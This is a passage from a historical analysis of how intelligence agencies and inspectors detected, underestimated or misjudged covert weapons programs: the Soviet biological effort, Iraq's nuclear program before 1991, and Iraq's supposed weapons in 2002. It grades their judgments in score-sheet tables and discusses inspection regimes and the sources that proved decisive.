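
### What the agencies wrote in the 1980s

Sverdlovsk was a military site, so even a perfect reconstruction of the accident there would not have revealed Biopreparat. The evidence about the civilian side is in later estimates, which the CIA has released with most of the detail blacked out.

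The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984) is a Special National Intelligence Estimate on biological and chemical warfare (BCW). The intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had added genetic engineering to its weapons research over the past decade. They conceded that there were medical reasons to study the same compounds, and that scientific evidence alone might never distinguish weapons research from drug development. Within weeks, a newspaper column, *Soviets Plotting Biotech War, President Told* (1984), reported that President Reagan had received a secret warning about the suspected program.

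CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) went further. It said that research was reportedly to take place in classified institutes across the country, which would keep only small "seed" cultures. In a crisis, the institutes would ship the cultures to chosen factories of the Microbiological Industry. These factories normally made civilian goods, but they had special equipment and could switch to weapons in days or weeks. This account is close to the real plan for wartime production, and it came four years before any senior insider defected. The word "reportedly" suggests that the agencies had it from a source and were not sure of it.

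In a 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency report, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by maintaining an offensive program.

Along with this accusation, American officials charged that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a fungal poison that became known as "yellow rain". The CIA recorded in one estimate that the highest levels of the government had determined that Soviet actions of this kind broke the treaty. The agencies cited the yellow rain charge as an established fact in both the 1984 and 1985 documents, but later investigations, some of them involving Meselson, found it unsubstantiated. An outsider in the mid-1980s could see that the same agencies were making both claims but could not inspect the evidence for either, so anyone who rightly distrusted the yellow rain claim had a reason to distrust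 the other.

### The defectors and the admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, and Leitenberg date the defection to late October, although Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik described the size and ambition of the whole organization, including its work on genetically engineered germs.

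The program continued after the American and British governments learned of it. President Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989 and did not raise the subject. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990, by Hoffman's account. (Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but a Politburo member's letter to Gorbachev about the program, dated May 15, fits Hoffman's date better.) Between the protest and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet leadership on as many as fifteen occasions, without success. Soviet officials allowed American and British experts to visit some Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and the visitors left more suspicious than before.

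The new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, conceded the violation to Bush in February 1992 and in public that spring. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region when the anthrax escaped. Also in 1992, Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who now calls himself Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and described the program. Leitenberg considers some of Alibek's account right and some wrong. The story about arming large SS-18 missiles with germs is one of the false parts, according to notes on Leitenberg's talk in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012). Soviet engineers had worked on the idea and dropped it.

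Russia later withdrew the admission. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, its official position has been that the Soviet program was purely defensive. Western experts gained access to the former Biopreparat plants but never to the three main military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether or when the program ended.

### Filling in the score sheet

The table below grades the American position at the end of 1985 on the five points that the score sheet asks about.

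| Line | The agencies' judgment by the end of 1985 | What defectors, documents and visits showed | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Soviet Union has a secret biological weapons program | It did | Right |
| Purpose | New agents for war, with civilian factories held in reserve | New agents for war, in an organization that was civilian mainly in name | Partly right |
| Scale | No overall figure in the released text | 40 to 50 facilities or more, about 65,000 people | Missed |
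| Sites | Sverdlovsk, and unnamed institutes and factories elsewhere | Sverdlovsk and dozens of others | Partly right |
| Progress | Prototypes of new agents perhaps ready for limited use, but not in large quantities | 13 agents tested by 1990, with unmodified strains still in the stockpile | Roughly right |

The mark for scale is the least certain, because the blacked-out pages may contain numbers. But the National Security Archive compared the American charges of the 1980s with what Alibek later revealed, and it also concluded that the charges had understated the problem.

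The agencies' more instructive mistake was about the program's purpose. The 1985 memorandum described factories that normally did civilian work and could be switched to weapons. But Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. Much of Biopreparat was a weapons organization that also sold some medicines. A government that believed the memorandum would have worried about what the Soviet Union might do in a war, but would have had less reason to demand an immediate halt.

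Pasechnik was the decisive source, and the detection lag was about 16 years, counting from the founding decree of 1973. The lag was shorter on the narrower question of whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. The agencies reached a firm judgment on that in March 1980, five years after the treaty took effect, because a missing filter had caused an accident. Without the accident, they would have had little evidence beyond the satellite pictures. Even the shorter lag was too long to prevent anything, since the Soviet Union had biological weapons before it signed the treaty.

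After the accidental leak, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where it built a plant that could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days. American officials learned the full extent of that plant only when a team visited in 1995. An agency that exposes one site may learn less about the program afterward, because the violator now knows which site to abandon.

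### Why the clues were not enough

A biological weapons plant looks like any other plant that grows microbes. Smithson points out that satellite images of such buildings reveal very little, and that telling peaceful from military work is barely easier from the inside. The equipment is dual-use, like the chips that run AI tools and agents. In 1984 the agencies concluded that satellites and other technical collection could not show whether the Soviets were producing biological agents at a given moment, and that establishing intent would be critical.

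Each clue also had an innocent explanation. The anthrax could have come from meat, the fences could have been protecting a vaccine institute, and the genetics research could have been for medicine. Suppose an analyst gives an institute a 10 percent chance of doing weapons work, then learns four facts about it, each twice as likely to be true of a weapons institute as of an ordinary one. If the analyst explains away each fact separately, the estimate stays at 10 percent. But together, the four facts multiply the odds by 16, which raises the chance to 64 percent. That calculation is right only if the facts are independent. Guards, fences and military visitors might all be there because the institute stores dangerous germs for legitimate reasons, in which case they amount to little more than one clue.

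Only someone who knew what the work was for could settle whether the program was offensive, and very few people in the Soviet program did. Smithson describes four levels of access. New scientists did what looked like ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. At the second level, managers told them that the work was secret but defensive, and they learned that it was for attack only at the third. A scientist who defected from the second level could have sincerely told a foreign agency that the program was legal. Almost nobody saw the whole program, and only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad.

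Intercepts from the Kremlin might not have helped much either. Leitenberg reads Politburo papers as proof that Gorbachev knew the illegal program existed, but officers and officials routinely misled their own leaders about it. The letter Gorbachev received the day after the May 1990 protest gave a very selective history. An agency that stole it would have learned that the Soviets were hiding something, but would have gotten a false account of what it was.

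Inspections might have helped expose Biopreparat, but the treaty did not provide for any. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* contrasts it with the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which has mandatory inspections and an agency to enforce them. The American agencies wrote in 1984 that even on-site inspection could not be relied on to catch forbidden work in time. Wellerstein doubts that this holds for production, because tons of anthrax are much harder to hide than a research project. Experience partly supports Wellerstein. The visits of January 1991 strengthened the case against Biopreparat, and in the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq uncovered a biological program among factories that also did civilian work. But the visitors of 1991 already had Pasechnik's account of what to look for. Inspectors at a Biopreparat factory in 1980 would have found pharmacists making real drugs. Davis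 adds that the program's leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive and were trying to develop mobile plants that inspectors could not find.

The lack of inspections also helped sustain a false belief among the Soviets. Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that KGB officers had briefed them all on a secret American program, which did not exist. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to send Moscow false reports of such a program, although Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. The Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, while workers were converting them for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The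 KGB briefings continued even though Soviet intelligence never identified a location for the supposed American program.

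## Reading an underestimate: Iraq's nuclear program before 1991

Unlike the treaty against biological weapons, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had inspectors, and Iraq joined it in 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad, to check the material that Iraq had declared. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the areas they checked took up not much more than a quarter of the site. During the 1980s Iraq built a secret nuclear weapons program, some of it in other parts of Tuwaitha. Western agencies suspected that a program existed, but they did not learn of its main method or most of its sites until after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

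### Iraq's route to a bomb after 1981

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, because Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Some historians doubt that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to that. Iraq then put most of its effort into enriching uranium, which it could do in buildings that looked like ordinary factories.

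Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs uranium that is around 90 percent uranium-235. The two kinds are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight.

Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses machines called calutrons. A calutron turns a uranium compound into vapor, gives the atoms an electric charge and fires them through a vacuum between the poles of a large magnet. The magnet bends the paths of the lighter atoms slightly more tightly. The radius of each path is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by only 0.6 percent. If the radius is one meter, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimeters apart after half a turn, in separate containers.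 Each machine handles only a thin beam, so a plant needs many machines, huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through a long series of them. Centrifuges use far less electricity than calutrons, but their rotors need unusually strong materials, such as special steel or carbon fiber. A state that wants many centrifuges therefore tends to make specialized purchases that can be traced.

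Iraq worked on both methods and on a chemical one. The IAEA reported in 1996 that Iraq had meant the chemical process to produce slightly enriched uranium for the calutrons to enrich further. Iraqi scientists also extracted about five grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha in three rounds, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of inspection reports. They used material from a research reactor that the inspectors visited.

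The United States enriched uranium with calutrons during the Second World War but abandoned them once a cheaper process worked, so weapons specialists tended to regard the method as obsolete. In the spring of 1991, governments shared some of their intelligence with the IAEA. It pointed to a centrifuge program, and the first inspectors set out to look for one. Thorne, who led a later inspection, objected to the word "obsolete". Engineers had made great progress with computers, magnets and particle accelerators in the 46 years since the war, so calutrons could be a practical choice for a state that did not mind the expense.

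The equipment for calutrons also attracted less suspicion. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed foreign-made coil winders, which wind the wire for large electromagnets, among the items inspectors were still looking for. Transformer factories also use coil winders, and Iraq claimed that its main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, made transformers.

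### What the coalition knew in January 1991

On January 16, 1991, just before the bombing began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear-related sites. UN inspectors eventually found more than 20 and described 16 of them as main facilities, according to an FAS inventory. Iraq had made the sites hard to identify by keeping its projects separate and giving the same place several names.

The gap between two and 20 somewhat exaggerates how little the agencies knew. A target list may leave out sites that an agency suspects but nobody considers worth bombing. The coalition also attacked at least one other site that American officials later discussed as a nuclear facility. Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams told reporters that aircraft had hit Al Atheer, a research center south of Baghdad, though he added that research could not help Iraq during the war (Los Angeles Times, 1991). But he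 said the coalition had not bombed Al Furat, where Iraq was building centrifuges, because it looked like a general industrial facility. So the agencies had missed an important site even for centrifuges, the method they expected Iraq to use. Most parts of the program survived the bombing.

The program was large. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives an initial cost estimate of about $5 billion and later estimates of twice that. David Kay, who had led the second inspection, told a Senate committee in October 1991 that the program had involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. He gave these early figures while Iraq was still hiding much of what it had done.

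How close Iraq came to a bomb depends on which plan one considers. Its scientists had done calculations for a weapon in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material, and had begun work on the firing system and the initiator, the part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. But the inspectors found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, although critics think that much less would do. Iraq's plutonium was less than a thousandth of the IAEA's figure.

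Iraq also had a faster plan. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and other countries turned against it, the government decided to make a weapon with enriched uranium from a safeguarded research reactor. Baker reports that Iraq gave up the plan because coalition bombing had accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel this "crash program" would have used. If Iraq had removed the fuel just after one of the twice-yearly inspections, the IAEA might not have noticed for almost six months. Baker's statement that Iraq "nearly" made nuclear weapons fits the crash program better than the enrichment plants.

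### How the program came to light

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and sent the IAEA to check. Iraq at first denied having any weapon-usable material. Its second declaration, on April 27, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium processing plant in the west. According to FAS's summary of the inspection reports, the declaration left out both calutron plants, both main centrifuge sites, Al Atheer and all the supporting factories.

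The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and found every important building at Tuwaitha in ruins. They located most of the declared nuclear material, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. They found no proof of a secret program, but someone had stripped the wrecked buildings of equipment and burned records. In one area, someone had apparently demolished some buildings further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed that the plant had needed an enormous supply of electricity, distributed through rows of identical cabinets. This made no sense for a transformer factory, and they could not yet explain it.

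Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. At about the same time, information arrived about a calutron program. Histories of the inspections usually credit an Iraqi defector, though Thorne writes only that the information "surfaced". Experts who had worked on the wartime American calutrons then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

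The second team spent late June chasing the equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. After intelligence located it again, the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. The guards refused to let them in, so two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many carrying the equipment in plain view. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors managed to photograph the convoy.

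On July 7 Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by three methods. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some of it bought from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. That is nearly 40 times the amount the IAEA treats as significant for making one bomb.

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. In September, acting on another tip from intelligence agencies, inspectors entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found documents the program's staff had failed to remove. Iraqi officials took most of the papers away for about six hours and later said they had removed those on weapon design. When the team would not hand over the papers it still had, officials kept the inspectors in a parking lot for days. The surviving papers included organization charts, payrolls and a progress report on the bomb, and they proved that Al Atheer's real purpose was to develop and produce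 nuclear weapons. In October, Iraq admitted that it had done research on weapons.

The inspectors still did not know everything by August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over more than half a million pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fiber for more than a thousand centrifuges. The new information mainly concerned the centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb. Iraq blamed Hussein Kamel for the concealment and claimed he had acted without the government's knowledge.

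By then, the inspectors had spent four years in a defeated country, with powers that ordinary inspectors don't have. The National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687 (1991)* (1997), an Iraqi government document, counts 34 teams and 573 inspections up to July 1997. The IAEA concluded that it had a technically coherent picture of the old program, but warned that finding no sign of forbidden work did not prove there was none.

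The calutrons, the documents and the centrifuge materials all came to light after someone outside the inspectorate supplied a lead or, in Hussein Kamel's case, frightened the government into talking. The inspectors then used their access to get proof that the intelligence agencies could not have obtained by themselves. The Tarmiya photographs show how much the inspectors and the agencies needed each other. The inspectors took the photographs before they knew about the calutrons, and the experts could interpret the images only because somebody had been inside the plant.

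### How the agencies and inspectors went wrong

Iraq's clean inspections before 1991 showed only that the declared material was still there. A state secretly enriching its own uranium would pass such inspections just as an honest state would. It has little reason to touch the declared material, because a theft would draw attention to the whole effort.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a secret enrichment program. Countries without a secret program pass inspection 99 percent of the time, and countries with one pass 97 percent of the time. After a clean inspection, the agency should lower its estimate only to 29.6 percent. Iraq's clean record was similarly weak evidence, so anyone who was much reassured by it misread it.

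The people who designed the inspections knew about this gap. According to experts cited by Baker, negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to detect secret facilities and tell the IAEA. The same assumption appears in an IAEA report, which states that these agencies would "probably" notice any significant undeclared plant under construction. In Iraq, the inspectors therefore depended on agencies that did not know where to look, while governments received regular reports that nothing was missing.

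The assumption that Iraq would use centrifuges made Tarmiya even harder to identify. Its power supply was a visible clue, but an analyst who expects centrifuges has no reason to look for a factory that consumes huge amounts of electricity. Better knowledge of calutrons would have helped with Tarmiya. It would not have revealed Al Furat, because the agencies already expected centrifuges and still mistook the factory that made them for an ordinary one.

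Iraq's foreign purchases should also have helped agencies assess the program. In November 1991 the inspectors concluded that Iraq had run a large, secure and well-funded buying network. Agencies had evidently not seen enough of it, or had not connected what they saw. This fits Bollfrass's finding that agencies did worse on programs that relied on imports.

The table below grades what the agencies knew on January 16, 1991, as far as we can tell from the target list and the intelligence they later gave the inspectors.

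| Line | The agencies' position in January 1991 | What inspectors later found | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Iraq probably has a secret nuclear program | It did | Right |
| Purpose | Material for a bomb | The same, and work on the bomb itself | Right |
| Scale | A limited effort, based on centrifuges | Three enrichment methods, perhaps 27,000 people and $5–10 billion | Far too low |
| Sites | Two on the target list | More than 20, including 16 main facilities | Mostly missed |
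| Progress | Any forecast left out the calutrons | A calutron plant, a planned duplicate and a partial weapon design, but only grams of material | Too low |

The mark for progress rests on the inference that an agency unaware of Iraq's main method could have predicted the right date only by luck.

The agencies took about ten years to detect the calutrons, counting from the bombing of Osirak to June 1991. The lag could be a year or two shorter, since Iraq may not have settled on the method immediately. The agencies suspected centrifuges earlier, but Iraq kept hiding the real location of its centrifuge development center even after its July 1991 declaration. The defector was probably the decisive source for the calutrons, supported by reconnaissance photographs. The captured documents were the decisive source for the weapon design.

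Discovery would almost certainly have taken longer without the war. Nobody discovered the calutrons while Iraq could refuse access to its undeclared sites. Agencies learned how far they had underestimated Iraq only because it lost the war, and remembering that surprise made some analysts more inclined to assume the worst in 2002.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA already had the right to demand special inspections outside declared facilities, but governments generally expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. It rarely used this power, and it had not used satellite images before the 1990s. After Iraq, governments asked the IAEA to get better at finding secret facilities, and in 1997 it adopted the model for the Additional Protocols that individual states now sign.

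In addition to its stocks of nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to report every building on the same site as a nuclear facility, uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a declared site, they can demand to see another building there within two hours.

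The protocol also covers places a state has not reported, but with more conditions. Inspectors start by taking environmental samples, because enrichment leaves behind uranium particles whose mix of isotopes differs from that of natural uranium. If the samples do not settle the matter, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors. If a state says it cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors at a neighboring location or in some other way.

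These rules would have caused Iraq serious trouble at Tuwaitha, where it kept calutron equipment in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, because nothing in the protocol would have led the IAEA to a supposed transformer factory, although a single visit with sampling equipment might have exposed it. The protocol also applies only to states that agree to it. By 2023 more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members had agreed, but many had not, and most governments do not consider it an obligation.

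### The record of safeguards since then

Safeguards have a much better record at declared sites than at hidden ones. According to Baker, no state in about fifty years is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreement that Iraq had. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never carried them out, and the few known diversions, including those in Yugoslavia and South Korea, involved tiny amounts. Baker relies on a wide range of sources that record no attempt to divert a significant quantity, but those sources would not include a diversion that nobody noticed.

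The result suggests that states took the inspections seriously, but many of them responded by working elsewhere. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Under the older agreements, the IAEA missed secret facilities, research or purchases in six of them. The exception was North Korea, where the first inspections showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

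Baker's count of investigations shows that the IAEA depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. It began its investigations in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly or entirely because of such tips. In Iraq, the fourth state, it had special powers from the Security Council.

The Additional Protocol has had only one serious test. While Iran was applying it, the IAEA asked to take samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which it had heard about from other governments. All three contained particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. That counts as a detection, but Baker could not establish how long it came after the original work, and the IAEA never learned exactly what Iran had done there. Most suspicions take a long time to resolve even in less hostile countries.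 The IAEA reported that in 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both agreements had any undeclared nuclear material or activity.

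## Reading a false alarm: Iraq in 2002

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, after Saddam Hussein stopped cooperating with them, and American agencies lost their best source of information on suspect sites there. In October 2002, as the United States prepared for war, the agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators then searched the country for more than a year and found only some chemical munitions made before 1991.

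### The estimate and what investigators found

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that most parts of its biological program were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They had only moderate confidence in their judgment that Iraq would probably have a nuclear bomb by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it.

Three agencies recorded dissents. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) saw at most a limited nuclear effort and refused to predict when it might produce a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program but rejected the most important evidence for it. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq had designed its new drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals, because their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance.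 No agency recorded a dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The Iraq Survey Group, which carried out the search after the invasion, published its conclusions in 2004. President Bush appointed a commission to find out why the agencies had been so wrong, and the Robb-Silberman commission (2005), in *Case Study*, compared the estimate with the group's findings. The score sheet for October 2002 looks like this:

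| Line | The agencies' judgment | What the Iraq Survey Group found | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Active chemical and biological programs and a reviving nuclear one | Nuclear work ended in 1991, chemical and biological stocks destroyed by about 1992 | False alarm |
| Purpose | Imported tubes for centrifuges, chemical plants for weapons | Tubes for rockets, chemical plants with no direct link to weapons | Wrong |
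| Scale | 100–500 tons of chemical agent, much of it new | No stockpile, only dozens of munitions from before 1991 | Wrong |
| Sites | Mobile germ factories, about 11 suspect ammunition depots | No mobile factories, no chemical weapons at the two most suspicious depots | Wrong |
| Progress | A nuclear bomb by about 2007–2009 | No work on a bomb, and fading skills | Wrong |

The agencies were right that Iraq was building missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed. They were also partly right about Saddam's intentions. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he meant to resume chemical weapons work once the UN lifted its economic sanctions.

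The decisive source for the main judgment on nuclear weapons was an attempt to buy aluminum tubes. For biological weapons it was an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, and for chemical weapons it was satellite images of trucks. There was no program to detect, so the nearest equivalent to a detection lag is the time the agencies took to give up a false belief. Iraq destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, and the CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

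### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. They obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges. The Department of Energy and INR thought they were bodies for a small artillery rocket, the Nasser 81, and the IAEA later agreed. The main technical arguments were these:

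| Feature | The case for centrifuges | The case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a rotor | Fourteen countries use it in rockets, and Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it did too |
| Diameter (81 mm) | Close to the size of an early centrifuge design | Exactly the size of the Nasser 81, and too narrow to enrich uranium well |
| Walls | Iraq had once built aluminum rotors with even thicker walls | Exactly as thick as the rocket's, and too thick for a good rotor |
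| Precision | Tighter than a rocket seemed to need | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which suggested a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

Scientists at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory found that centrifuges with such narrow rotors could enrich uranium, but badly. The carbon-fiber machine that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the narrow-rotor machines to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 of them, and no country seeking its first bombs had ever run that many.

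The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without extensive foreign help were old designs with aluminum rotors. The argument was reasonable, but one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and many CIA and DIA analysts treated this as evidence that it would. But the tubes exactly matched a rocket already in Iraq's arsenal. This was much stronger evidence that they were for rockets, because centrifuge parts would match only by coincidence or as a disguise. INR also noticed that Iraq had taken unusually little care to keep the purchases secret.

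The CIA was confident partly because the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, had called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them a year earlier. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

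The Iraq Survey Group later found ordinary reasons for the strict specifications. Iraq's rockets were inaccurate, and to try to make them more accurate, engineers afraid of their demanding boss had tightened the requirements. Some evidence still fits this account poorly. Shortly before the war, for example, Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets.

The estimate's wording hid how weak the nuclear case was. It attributed the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its program to "most agencies", but those agencies disagreed about the evidence. The CIA and DIA would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes and relied on other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets and reports about African uranium, which no other agency considered sufficient. The commission quotes a Department of Energy analyst who admitted that the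 department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the nuclear judgment.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad. The commission did not name the foreign service that handled him, but Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, citing press reports, identifies it as Germany's. The Germans questioned him and passed his information to the DIA, but they would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports based on his account. He said that factories on trucks had been making germs for weapons since 1997.

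The DIA's human intelligence service did not try to check Curveball's background. Its officials thought their job was to pass on his reports and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his account detailed and technically plausible, but detail and plausibility could not show that he had ever worked on the program he described.

Warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when an American officer met him and noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his information, but that some of his behavior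 was typical of fabricators.

That autumn a CIA division chief asked the German service for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, its representative answered over lunch that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story. At a heated meeting of CIA officers in December, an operations officer said that nobody had properly vetted him. A senior analyst of Iraq's biological weapons defended his reporting as detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed.

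A CIA memorandum on the meeting listed reasons to trust Curveball. One was that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that no such replication had happened, and that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's story at the UN on February 5, 2003. Nobody had told him about the doubts. The division chief said he had warned the CIA director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech. Tenet denied it, and McLaughlin did not remember being warned.

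The estimate credited the information about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were only three, and each had supplied one report. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of them, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator, but it never withdrew the report, so analysts used it again. Another source recanted in 2003. The agencies never learned who the third was.

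After the invasion, Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the program had begun. He had also described an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. The Iraq Survey Group examined two captured trailers and concluded they were for making hydrogen. CIA officers finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall.

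### The trucks

Curveball's reports also changed the minds of some chemical weapons analysts, who had gradually been coming to think that Iraq had little left. They reasoned that a country hiding a biological program was probably hiding a chemical one too.

The agencies' main evidence that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons was satellite imagery. In the 1980s Iraq had used a distinctive type of tanker truck when it moved chemical weapons, and in spring 2002 analysts began to see these trucks at ammunition depots. They inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. They took the amount of traffic to mean that the army already had the weapons, and concluded from this that Iraq had resumed production within the past year. The agencies had high confidence in this conclusion, but if each of the three inferences had an 80 percent chance of being right when the one before it was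 right, the chance that all three were right was only 51 percent.

Even the rise in traffic may not have been real. From 2001 through 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, and analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. With more pictures, they would have seen more trucks even if Iraq moved the same number as before. Imagery specialists who looked again after the war concluded that the activity was probably routine maintenance and supply.

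### The uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. One of its reports contained the supposed text of the agreement. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask about it. Niger's former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. But he also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he had taken to mean uranium. Both people who suspected Iraq and people who doubted the story could have found support in his account.

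The agencies mentioned the deal in the body of the estimate but left it out of the main conclusions. INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". A few days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the deal. INR soon warned the other agencies that the documents might be fake, but the CIA's analysts did not get copies for several months. Meanwhile, the CIA kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning INR's doubts. In January 2003, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi efforts to buy African uranium.

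When the IAEA received the documents, its experts immediately concluded that they were forgeries. The documents contained false signatures, misspellings and a reference to a law that was no longer in force. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April 2003.

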